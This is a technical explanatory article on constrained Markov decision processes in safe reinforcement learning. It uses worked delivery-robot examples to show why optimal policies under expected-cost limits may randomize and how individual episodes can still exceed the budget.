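# Randomized policies in constrained Markov decision processes and safety limits met only on average

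## Policies, episodes and limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty, maximizing one quantity, the reward, while keeping at least one other, the cost, within a limit. The cost may stand for fuel, delay, time above a speed limit or contact with an obstacle. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had in mind communication networks and computers, whose operators might want the highest average payoff subject to a cap on how often the system crashes. Most later authors cite Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the definition. The conflicting quantities there are delays, losses and throughput. The model has since become a common starting point for safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and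 error and must keep the harm they do within limits.

The limit in a constrained Markov decision process normally applies to the expected cost, which is an average over all possible runs, and the best policy under such a limit may have to choose its actions at random. A system's expected cost can therefore equal the limit even though its actual cost exceeds the limit in most runs.

### The model

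At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, such as a robot's position and speed or the length of a queue. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The word "Markov" refers to this property. The agent also receives a reward r and incurs a cost c, which is usually zero or positive. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out.

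Adding up the rewards of one episode gives its total reward R, and adding up the costs gives the episode cost C. Both vary from run to run, because the starting state, the environment and sometimes the policy itself involve chance. The expected cost of a policy π, written E_π[C], is the average of C over all the episodes that π could produce, each weighted by its probability, and the expected reward E_π[R] is the same average for R. With a budget b, the CMDP problem is to

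maximize E_π[R] over policies π, subject to E_π[C] ≤ b.

Without the second half this would be an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests agents on simulated running robots. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, each step above a set speed has a cost of 1, and the budget is 25. A policy satisfies the constraint if its episodes average no more than 25 speeding steps, however those steps are spread over episodes.

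Papers set up the problem in different ways. Some include several costs, each with its own budget. Many discount the future, multiplying rewards and costs at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1, so that later ones count for less. Some state the limit as a floor. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the constrained quantity is a second reward, such as the connectivity of a wireless network, which must reach a threshold. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the same convention. Changing the sign turns a floor on connectivity into a ceiling on lost connectivity, so results for one form carry over to the other.

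### Deterministic, stochastic and mixture policies

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy assigns each state a fixed set of probabilities over actions, and the agent draws a new action from them at every step. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that in a finite problem with K limits on long-run average cost, the agent never needs to randomize in more than K states.

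A mixture policy consists of several complete policies, each with a probability attached. The agent draws one of them before the episode starts and follows it to the end, as both *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) and *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) describe. The mixture's expected cost is therefore the average of the members' expected costs, weighted by their probabilities, and the same goes for reward. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) derives this rule for two policies by conditioning on which one is drawn. If one policy has an expected cost of 2 and another of 12, drawing them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 gives a mixture with an expected cost of 5.

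Averaging two policies' action probabilities state by state gives a stochastic policy whose expected return is generally not the average of theirs. Changing an action early in an episode changes which states come later, and expected return is in general neither convex nor concave as a function of the action probabilities.

The term "mixed policy" can confuse readers of the older papers because its meaning varies. Beutler and Ross use it for a policy that tosses a biased coin independently at every step, which is a stochastic policy in the sense above. *Double Duality* (2024), a paper on training methods for constrained problems, uses it for a policy drawn at the start and followed throughout, crediting Altman. "Randomized policy" is a safe term for either.

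### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot makes one decision per episode, choosing at the depot door between a cautious route, which earns 4 and costs 0, and a shortcut, which earns 10 and costs 10. The budget is 6.

If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward is 4(1 − p) + 10p = 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 10p. The budget of 6 allows any p up to 0.6. Since expected reward rises with p, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.6, which gives an expected reward of 7.6 and an expected cost of 6.

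| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Expected cost within budget? | Episodes that cost more than 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 4 | 0 | yes | none |
| Shortcut with probability 0.6 | 7.6 | 6 | yes | 60% |
| Always shortcut | 10 | 10 | no | all |

Only two deterministic policies exist here, and the shortcut exceeds the budget, so a robot that may not randomize earns 4. It would earn the same with a budget of 1 or 9, because each deterministic policy costs either 0 or 10 per delivery. The randomized robot uses the full budget of 6 on average, but no single delivery costs 6, since 60% cost 10 and 40% cost nothing.

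When each episode has a single decision, tossing the coin at the door is equivalent to drawing a whole policy at random beforehand, so the robot's policy is both a stochastic policy and a mixture of policies. If an episode has several decisions, the two methods can have the same expected cost but very different distributions of episode costs.

### Three gaps

The claim that a trained agent satisfies its cost limit may be true on average but false in the sense the listener has in mind. This can happen in three ways, and the robot example illustrates each one.

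The average of the trained policies can meet a cost limit that individual policies break. Each round of training yields a policy, and for primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting a penalty on cost, the standard guarantee covers the mixture of all the rounds. Suppose ten rounds of training gave the robot the shortcut six times and the cautious route four times. The mixture has an expected cost of 6, which equals the budget. The policy from the last round, which engineers would normally install, costs 10 if it takes the shortcut and 0 if it takes the cautious route. Lu and colleagues point out that a mixture's guarantee holds only in expectation over the random selection and that any single policy "may significantly violate the constraints". To keep the guarantee, an operator would have to store every policy from training and keep drawing among them. A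 depot that drew once and kept the result for a year would have a 60% chance that every delivery that year cost 10.

A randomized policy can also behave differently from its deterministic version. Even if training produces the 0.6 policy itself, the owner may refuse to let chance choose the route. The blog post on the reward hypothesis argues that randomly choosing what each customer sees on a website raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability, and that the same applies to autonomous driving. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) considers only deterministic policies for similar reasons, with aircraft operations as the example. The natural way to remove the randomness is to always take the most likely action. For the robot, that is the shortcut, which exceeds the budget by 4. Switching to the cautious route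 meets the limit but gives up 3.6 of the 7.6 in reward. Sometimes the randomness is removed simply as part of testing. Tetteh and Fleming run their final policies with the deterministic mean action, so their measurements describe the deterministic version of each policy.

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost while individual episodes exceed it. Even if the robot does toss its biased coin every morning, and the owner accepts that, six deliveries in ten cost 10 against a budget of 6. Tetteh and Fleming give a more extreme example with a budget of 25. A policy whose cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10% has a mean cost of 10, well within the limit, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

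Individual runs can exceed a limit on expected cost even when the policy is deterministic. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with deterministic policies in an environment with a random starting state and random noise at every step, so two runs of the same policy can cost different amounts. Their safety requirement is unusually strict in that it applies to the policy used in every episode of learning as well as to the final one. But it limits only each policy's expected cost, so an unlucky run can still exceed the budget.

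Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. A training method that reliably produced the single 0.6 policy would make clear which policy the guarantee covers, but 60% of deliveries would still have a cost of 10.

### Why the limit is on the expectation

Constraints usually limit expected cost because it is linear. If reward and cost are discounted the same way, then for any multiplier λ the expected total of r − λc equals the expected reward minus λ times the expected cost. Methods for maximizing a single reward can therefore also be used on the constrained problem, and in finite problems a linear program finds the best policy efficiently. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of expected-cost constraints to the structure that reward and cost share.

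Their survey compares it with six other formulations, several of them stricter. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. An almost-sure budget requires the cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability one, and an almost-sure step constraint does the same for the cost of each step. These constraints change the robot's best policy considerably. If the shortcut counts as unsafe and the cap is 10%, the robot can take it one time in ten and earns 4.6 on average. If every episode must cost 6 or less, the robot can only take the cautious route, so it gains nothing by randomizing.

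The right form of limit depends on what the cost represents. If the robot's cost is electricity, the 0.6 policy uses about 6,000 units over 1,000 deliveries, typically within about 150. The depot's bill is the same whichever deliveries used the power, so deliveries that use little power offset those that use a lot. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends whole-episode limits for quantities such as total energy consumption, and treats limits at every step as essential for avoiding accidents.

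If the cost is injury to pedestrians, averaging makes much less sense, since four harmless deliveries don't compensate the people hurt on the other six. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says that collision avoidance typically requires a vehicle to keep a minimum distance at all times. It adds that such hard limits are difficult for a learning agent and often depend on an external safety filter. *Saute RL* (2022) argues for constraints met with probability one, using the example of a vehicle that could cause a catastrophe if it kept to its lane only "on average".

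A budget on expected cost can still limit accidents. If the cost counts accidents, the probability that an episode contains at least one is at most the expected number, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the two kinds of limit. An expected-cost budget of 0.01 collisions per delivery keeps the share of deliveries with a collision at or below 1%. This protects pedestrians only if the deployed policy's own expected cost is within the budget, which the average of ten training rounds does not ensure. Even 1% may be far too high, since a fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a year could have 100 collisions and still be within its budget.

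## Why the best policy under a cost limit may have to randomize

The delivery robot does best by taking the shortcut with probability 0.6, because one of its deterministic policies exceeds the cost limit and the other incurs no cost. The same thing happens in problems with many states and decisions. Each policy can be represented by a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite problem, these points fill a region with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. Some corner always has the highest expected reward, even after a cost limit cuts off part of the region. But the new corners created by the cut usually belong to policies that randomize, so the best policy within the limit may be one of those.

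### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is its list of visit counts. For each state s and action a, it gives the expected number of times the policy takes a in s. In a discounted problem, this is

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, give an example with a delivery truck that can be in good condition, at risk of failure, or broken. The best policy delivers appliances while the truck is in good condition, services it once it is at risk, and repairs it if it is broken. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in each state, the occupancy measure is about 4.9 for delivering appliances, 4.8 for servicing, 0.3 for repairing, and zero for all other entries. These add up to 10, the sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + .... The 0.3 comes only from episodes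 that start with a broken truck, since this policy always services the truck before it can fail.

Conventions differ slightly between papers. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* multiplies every entry by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1. In problems with a fixed number of steps, authors usually keep a separate list for each step, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) shows that the entries in each list add up to 1.

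Given the visit counts x(s, a), the expected reward is the sum of r(s, a) · x(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of c(s, a) · x(s, a). Both are linear in x, even though neither is linear in the policy's action probabilities when an episode has several decisions. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, note that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected total for every reward function. Either both policies therefore meet a limit on expected cost or neither does, even if the costs of their individual episodes are very different.

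### The linear program

An arbitrary list of non-negative numbers need not be an occupancy measure, because an agent can only act in a state as often as it gets there. For every state s′, the numbers must satisfy

Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability that an episode starts in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The left side is the total number of visits to s′. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in s′ or by moving in from another state (or staying put). Dolgov and Durfee describe these equations as conservation of flow, as if the visits were water passing through a network of pipes.

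Any non-negative x that satisfies all the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The constrained problem is therefore to

maximize Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a), subject to the flow equation for every state, Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ b, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it in polynomial time. Each additional cost with its own budget adds one linear constraint.

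The solver returns visit counts, and dividing by the total for each state turns them into a policy:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′).

If the solution has the agent take one action in a state 3 times on average and another action once, the policy takes the first action there with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. In states the agent never visits, the policy can take any action. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the same formula for each step of a fixed-length problem, where the policy may change from step to step.

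The blog post proves that the normalized policy has the same occupancy measure it was built from. The proof starts with any policy, even one whose choices depend on everything that has happened so far, and forms the normalized policy from its visit counts. With the normalized policy's action probabilities fixed, the flow equations have one unknown per state, the number of visits to it, and exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Both policies' visit counts satisfy these equations, so they must be the same. An agent that only has to meet a limit on expected cost can therefore do as well with a stochastic policy that looks only at the current state as with any policy that remembers the past.

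### What the budget does to the corners

A linear function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie. Denardo and colleagues state the standard result that, without a budget, the corners of the set of occupancy measures are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

Dolgov and Durfee reach the same conclusion by counting. A bounded linear program with n equations always has an optimal solution with at most n non-zero entries. Here there is one flow equation per state, so n is the number of states. If an episode can start in any state, the agent visits every state, and each state needs at least one non-zero entry. Each state therefore has exactly one, and the agent takes a single action there, as in the truck example, which has three states and three non-zero entries.

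For the delivery robot with two routes, the only flow equation is that the frequencies of the cautious route and the shortcut add up to 1. The possible occupancy measures form a line segment from (1, 0), always cautious, to (0, 1), always shortcut. Reward rises steadily towards the shortcut end. The budget of 6 removes everything beyond (0.4, 0.6), which becomes the new end of the segment and the best point on it.

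Suppose the robot also has a canal path, which earns 8 and costs 5. The occupancy measures now form a triangle with a route at each corner. The budget line, where expected cost is exactly 6, crosses the two sides that meet at the shortcut. It cuts off that corner, leaving a region with four corners.

| Corner | Cautious | Canal path | Shortcut | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
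| Always cautious | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Always canal path | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Cut on the cautious–shortcut side | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Cut on the canal–shortcut side | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 6 |

The best policy takes the canal path 80% of the time and the shortcut 20% of the time. Always taking the canal path would earn 8 and leave 1 unit of the budget unused. Taking the shortcut 20% of the time uses that unit and adds 0.4 to the expected reward. With a budget of 5, the line would pass through the canal corner and the best policy would be deterministic. Randomizing helps when the budget falls between the costs of the deterministic policies on the outer edge of the region, as it does for most values of b.

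### How much randomization is enough

The counting argument also limits how much the agent needs to randomize. With K budgets, the linear program has K more lines than states, so some optimal solution has at most K more non-zero entries than there are states. Every visited state needs one, so the policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic policy would. These extra actions may be spread over K states, with two possible actions in each, or they may all be in one state. A budget that the solution does not use up adds no extra action.

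The robot's best policy can reach this bound. Suppose each trip along the canal path also makes 10 units of noise, the other routes are silent, and expected noise may not exceed 5 units. The robot can then take the canal path at most half the time. Its best policy takes the cautious route with probability 0.15, the canal path with probability 0.5 and the shortcut with probability 0.35. This policy earns 8.1 on average and uses both budgets in full. With two budgets, it needs three actions, two more than a deterministic policy.

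Beutler and Ross proved a version of this result for a single limit on long-run average cost, with finitely many states but possibly a continuous range of actions, which a finite linear program doesn't cover. They assume that the system can reach one particular state from every other state under every deterministic policy. They also assume that the limit rules out the policy that would otherwise be best, and that at least one deterministic policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. Under these conditions, some optimal policy is either deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies by tossing a biased coin at every step. In a note added in proof, they strengthen this to a policy that randomizes between two actions in at most one state.

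Their proof uses a multiplier λ ≥ 0 instead of occupancy measures, and considers policies that maximize expected reward minus λ times expected cost. Suppose a policy f does this for some λ and has expected cost exactly b. Then any policy u that meets the limit satisfies R(u) ≤ R(f) − λ(b − C(u)), where R and C are the expected reward and cost. Since C(u) is at most b, R(u) is at most R(f). So it is enough to find a λ for which some maximizing policy has expected cost exactly b.

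As the price rises, the cost of the best policy never increases, but it can jump from above the budget b to below it. For the robot with two routes, it drops from 10 to 0 when the price passes 0.6. At the price where the jump occurs, Beutler and Ross find two optimal deterministic policies, one costing more than b and one costing less. Every coin-toss mixture of the two is also optimal at that price, and its cost changes continuously with the bias of the coin, so some bias makes the cost equal b.

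The right coin bias can be hard to find. It is easy for the robot, whose expected cost is 10p, but Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote that the long-run behavior of a coin-toss mixture is not necessarily the weighted average of the long-run behavior of its two policies. Switching at random between two deterministic policies with the same long-run average can even do worse than following either one, unless both satisfy the optimality equation. The Lagrange multiplier method can also fail if the lowest-cost policy only just meets the limit, because there may be no finite multiplier that works.

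*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on average cost, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states. The proof covers finite problems that are "unichain", meaning that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) proves a similar bound, at most one randomization per constraint, for countably infinitely many states under much weaker conditions.

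*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) covers discounted problems with a countable state space and any finite number of constraints. If at least one policy meets all K constraints, some optimal stochastic policy uses at most K more actions, in total across all states, than a deterministic policy.

Limiting the number of states where the agent randomizes doesn't limit the number of coin tosses, since a robot that randomizes at only one junction tosses a coin each time it returns there, possibly infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that there is also an optimal policy that becomes deterministic after some step, with randomization adding at most K actions before then. In its early steps, however, this policy's rule for choosing actions may change over time.

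### Splitting a stochastic policy into deterministic ones

With a single budget, the best corner typically lies on an edge between two deterministic policies, so its occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs. Picking one of the two policies at random with those weights therefore gives the same expected reward and cost. For K constraints, Feinberg and Shwartz show that some mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) proves the corresponding result for long-run average costs with very general state and action spaces.

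Denardo and colleagues add that the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. In a finite problem with one cost limit, the agent therefore needs at most two deterministic policies, which differ in only one state. To inspect the whole mixture, an engineer would have to check only one policy and one alternative decision.

The probability of drawing each policy generally differs from the probability of taking each action. Suppose a robot at a junction can wait or drive on at each step, driving on ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.5. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step makes an average of 4/3 discounted visits to the junction, split equally between waiting and driving on. A robot that always waits makes 2 discounted visits, and one that drives on immediately makes 1. To match the coin-tossing policy's averages, the always-wait policy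 must therefore be drawn with probability 1/3, although the coin-tossing policy waits with probability 1/2 at each step.

The formula of Denardo and colleagues calculates an action's weight by dividing the number of times the stochastic policy takes that action in a state by the number of visits that a policy always taking it there would make. The weight for always waiting is therefore (2/3)/2 = 1/3, and the weight for driving on immediately is (2/3)/1 = 2/3. Tossing a fair coin at each step has the same occupancy measure as a mixture that waits forever in one episode out of three, so their expected discounted totals agree for any reward and any cost. This holds even though a third of the mixture's episodes never end, while the coin-tossing policy's episodes end with probability 1.

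*Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) gives an algorithm that splits a stochastic policy into deterministic ones, even when the policy randomizes in several states. The algorithm starts with any deterministic policy made up of actions that the stochastic policy uses, and gives it as much weight as possible without exceeding the stochastic policy's visit count for any action. This uses up the visits to at least one action in some state. The algorithm subtracts the visits it has accounted for, switches to another action in that state, and repeats the process until no visits are left. For constrained problems, the paper first computes an optimal stochastic policy and then splits it.

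Some policies in the chain may get zero weight. In one example by Denardo and colleagues, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and never leaves it. In either state, it chooses between two actions with a fair coin. The mixture gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two policies that disagree in both states. The policy between them in the chain has zero weight and is included only so that each policy differs from the next in just one state.

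### Dependence on the starting state

The starting distribution μ appears in the flow equations, so changing it changes which occupancy measures are possible. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent need not change its policy in response, because some deterministic policy is best for every starting distribution. Dolgov and Durfee call such a policy uniformly optimal and note, citing a 1983 book by Kallenberg, that constrained problems do not in general have one.

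Suppose the delivery robot sometimes starts from a second depot, where the only route has zero cost. If it starts at the main depot with probability β and takes the shortcut from there with probability p, its expected cost is 10βp. The best p is 0.6 when β = 1, as before, and 0.8 when β = 0.75. Once β is 0.6 or lower, the robot can take the shortcut every time it starts at the main depot. The best p rises even though the routes, rewards and costs at the main depot stay the same, because the zero-cost deliveries from the second depot leave more of the budget for it. A policy can therefore meet a budget of 6 on average over starting points while incurring a cost of 10 on every delivery from one of them.

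The blog post has a small example of the same effect. An agent starts on the left or on the right and must keep a second reward at or above zero on average. Only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the right, it earns 1 of each reward. From the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, earning 1 of the main reward and losing 1 of the second. If it starts on the left with probability β greater than 0.5, the best policy stays there with probability (2β − 1)/β, which is 2/3 for β = 0.75 and 1 for β = 1.

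Always staying is the best policy for an agent that is certain to start on the left, and also for one that is certain to start on the right, where it has no choice to make. But with β = 0.75, always staying earns only 0.25, while the best policy earns 0.5. So a policy can be optimal from each starting state separately without being optimal when the starting state is random.

A designer could impose the limit separately from each of many starting states, as some researchers at DeepMind have suggested in a post. They note that the agent may then need a memory to avoid losing too much reward. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, show why one policy may not serve all starting states. Their example has two states and two kinds of cost. Action l incurs only the first kind, and action r only the second. An agent that starts in state A can choose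 to incur only the first kind, and an agent that starts in B can choose to incur only the second. But no policy that depends only on the current state and the time can do both, because agents from the two starting states can later reach the same state at the same time, where they would have to act differently. An agent that remembered its starting state could do both.

This dependence also rules out backward induction, the usual way to compute a best policy in problems of fixed length. Backward induction finds the best action in every state at the last step, then works back to the first. It relies on the best action in a state being the same however the agent got there. Under a cost limit, how much cost the agent should accept in one state depends on how often it visits the others and how much cost it incurs there. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*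 (2020) therefore replaces backward induction with the linear program, which optimizes the policy for all states together.

### Why no reward function singles out the randomized policy

Training an agent in the ordinary way on the single reward r − λ*c is not guaranteed to solve the constrained problem, even if the designer knows the right Lagrange multiplier λ* from Beutler and Ross's proof. Both the blog post and *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on training methods for constrained problems, call the contrary assumption the scalarization fallacy.

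In the robot's case with two routes, the right penalty is 0.6 per unit of cost. The cautious route then scores 4, and the shortcut scores 10 − 0.6 × 10, which is also 4. The robot gets the same score whatever its probability of taking the shortcut, so a training method that maximizes the score perfectly could return the policy that takes the shortcut with probability 0.6, or one that always takes it and has a cost of 10. The shortcut scores higher if the penalty is slightly lower, and the cautious route scores higher if it is slightly higher, so no penalty makes the randomized policy better than both.

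Any reward function over the same states and actions that makes the randomized policy optimal also makes the deterministic policies it mixes optimal, including the one that exceeds the cost limit. The randomized policy's expected total reward is a weighted average of those policies' totals, and an average can equal the maximum only if every policy with positive weight also reaches the maximum.

The blog post compares this with rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, even always playing rock. The reason to play each move a third of the time is that the opponent can exploit any other strategy by changing theirs. In the constrained problem, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of cost, has the role of the opponent. The right policy must be best at the current multiplier and must also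 leave the multiplier unchanged, which here means that its expected cost equals the budget.

Scalarization does work when the limit is extreme. *ReLOAD* notes that if the threshold is close to the constrained quantity's highest or lowest possible value, one of the rewards dominates and an ordinary Markov decision process gives nearly the right answer. If the robot's budget is 10 or more, a penalty weight of zero is enough, and if the budget is 0, any weight above 0.6 keeps the robot on the cautious route.

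These results bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that a suitable reward exists if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rational choice, and shows that constrained problems can violate two of them, independence and continuity. The preferences of the robot with two routes violate both axioms if it ranks every policy that exceeds the budget below every policy that meets it and otherwise prefers more reward.

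Independence requires that if one option is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. The robot prefers always taking the cautious route to always taking the shortcut, because the shortcut exceeds the budget. If each option is mixed half and half with the cautious route, the first is unchanged and earns 4. The second takes the shortcut half the time, with an average cost of 5 and average earnings of 7, so the robot now prefers it, which violates independence.

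Continuity requires that, if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. For the robot, the 0.6 policy ranks first, always cautious second and always shortcut last. Mixing any amount of always shortcut into the 0.6 policy raises the expected cost above 6, which makes the mixture worse than always cautious. The 0.6 policy alone earns 7.6, which is better than always cautious. So no mixture of the two is exactly as good as always cautious, and the ranking violates continuity.

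Maximizing the expected total of a single reward always satisfies both axioms, so no such reward can reproduce this ranking. The blog post concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits on expected values. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also allows the opposite reading, that a hard limit on an average is not a rational goal.

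## Where the coin is tossed and what each episode then costs

Policies with the same expected cost can produce very different episodes, depending largely on when the agent randomizes and what it chooses between. For example, suppose an agent acts for ten steps per episode. At each step it can work, which earns 1 and costs 1, or rest, which earns and costs nothing. Its expected cost per episode must not exceed 5, so it can earn at most 5 on average, and any policy that works five steps on average is optimal.

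### Four ways to use a budget of 5

The agent can toss a fair coin before each episode and either work at all ten steps or rest at all ten. Each episode costs 10 or 0, with a variance of 25, and half of all episodes go over budget by 5.

If the agent instead tosses the coin at every step, the episode cost is the number of heads in ten tosses, which has a binomial distribution with variance 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5. About 89% of episodes cost between 3 and 7, and only one in 1,024 costs 10. The agent still exceeds its budget in 37.7% of episodes, because the budget equals the average cost. About 24.6% of episodes cost exactly 5, and the rest split evenly between higher and lower costs. The size of the excess changes more than its frequency. Episodes that go over budget do so by 1.6 on average, compared with 5 for the single toss.

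An agent that works at odd steps and rests at even ones has a total cost of exactly 5 in every episode. This policy is deterministic but depends on time, so the agent needs a clock or a memory of its last action.

The operator can also toss the coin only once, when the system goes into service, and install whichever policy comes up. Half of all systems deployed this way work at every step and cost 10 in every episode, and the other half never work.

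| When the coin is tossed | Episode cost | Variance of episode cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each episode | 10 or 0 | 25 | 50% |
| At every step | 0 to 10, most often 5 | 2.5 | 37.7% |
| Never (alternate work and rest) | 5 | 0 | none |
| Once, at deployment | always 10 or always 0 | 25 across systems, 0 within one | all in half of the systems, none in the others |

Before any coin lands, all four have an expected reward and an expected cost of 5.

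When the agent tosses the coin at every step, longer episodes bring the cost closer to the budget in relative terms, but the agent does not go over budget less often. With 1,000 steps and a budget of 500, it goes over budget in 48.7% of episodes, but by more than 50 in fewer than one in a thousand.

Frequent tossing can also make an agent's behavior erratic. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. A car that picked one driving policy at random before setting off would behave consistently throughout, though its cost might vary more from trip to trip.

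### Keeping the result of one toss

If the agent tosses the coin before each episode, the high and low costs average out, and after a year of daily episodes the average cost per episode is usually between 4.5 and 5.5. With a single toss at deployment, the average after a year is exactly 10 or exactly 0, and it will be the same after ten years. The system's expected cost is 5 before that toss, but neither of the two policies that the operator might install has an expected cost of 5.

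With several systems, it also matters whether they share a toss. Suppose 100 copies of the ten-step agent each run one episode a day, with a combined budget of 500. If one toss each morning decides for the whole fleet, the day's cost is 1,000 or 0. If each machine tosses its own coin, the daily total averages 500 with a standard deviation of 50, and exceeds 600 on fewer than 2% of days. The difference matters a great deal if the cost is a load on a shared power supply, but not to someone who lives next to one machine and bears only its cost, which is 10 on half of all days in both cases.

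If each machine tosses its own coin once, at installation, the fleet's total cost will be the same every day and probably close to 500. But about 50 machines will account for all of it, each imposing a cost of 10 on its neighbors every day. An operator who looked only at fleet totals would not notice this. Installing one randomly drawn policy on every machine is riskier still, because the fleet's total cost will then be either 1,000 every day or zero every day.

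### What equal occupancy measures preserve

The ten-step agent works with probability ½ at each step, whether it tosses the coin once per episode or at every step. Both policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. As a result, their expected totals are equal for every reward and cost that adds up over steps, even if the cost of working varies by step.

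Strict alternation matches the two coin-tossing policies only when every step counts the same. If working cost 2 at odd steps and nothing at even ones, both coin-tossing policies would still cost 5 on average, but an agent that worked at the odd steps would cost 10. If the agent instead tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to start with work or rest, and then alternates, it works with probability ½ at every step. This policy therefore has the same occupancy measure as the other two randomized policies, and with the original costs it still spends exactly 5 in every episode. Under those costs, the variance of the episode cost is 25 for the policy that tosses once to choose work or rest for the whole episode, 2.5 for the one that tosses at every step, and 0 for alternation with a random start.

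Two of the three policies toss their only coin before the episode starts, one to choose between always and never working, the other to choose between two schedules with five work steps each. The timing of the toss therefore doesn't determine the variance by itself. Denardo and colleagues also cite a general result that any stochastic policy whose probabilities depend only on the state and the time produces the same distribution of runs as some mixture of deterministic policies that may depend on time. For example, tossing a coin at each of ten steps is equivalent to drawing one of 1,024 work schedules before the episode.

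The result fails if the deterministic policies cannot depend on time. The ten-step agent then has only two such policies, always working and never working, and no mixture of them produces an episode that costs 4. But theorems about occupancy measures, such as those in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025), usually give a mixture of these time-independent policies, which matches the stochastic policy's averages but may not produce the same episodes.

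*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) shows that a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, can match the occupancy measure of a policy with memory even without discounting, under a mild condition. Its example is an agent that can either repeat a loop or end the episode. One policy repeats the loop a fixed number of times, say four, and then stops. If each loop costs 1, every episode costs 4. Without discounting, the matching memoryless policy loops with probability 4/5 each time and also costs 4 on average, but it loops more than four times in 33% of episodes and at least ten times in 11%.

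The match also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the matching policy loops with probability 0.84. Its discounted cost equals that of the four-loop policy, but it loops 5.2 times on average. An engineer who matched discounted costs and then counted loops would find both the average and some individual episodes over budget.

Laroche and colleagues also show that the matching policy gives positive probability to every run the original can produce, and the example shows that it can also produce runs the original cannot. Replacing a policy that uses memory with its memoryless match therefore keeps every costly run possible and may add new ones. Policies with the same occupancy measure can differ in the variance of the episode cost, its worst case and how often it exceeds the budget, unless the state records the cost so far.

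The theory of Laroche and colleagues applies to policies that reset their memory at the start of each episode. It doesn't cover a system that tosses a coin once at deployment and keeps the result, because no single occupancy measure describes that system both before and after the toss. For a series of policies recorded during training, they instead consider drawing one at random for each episode. A single memoryless policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of that mixture, but not the distribution of its episode costs.

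### Tightening the budget

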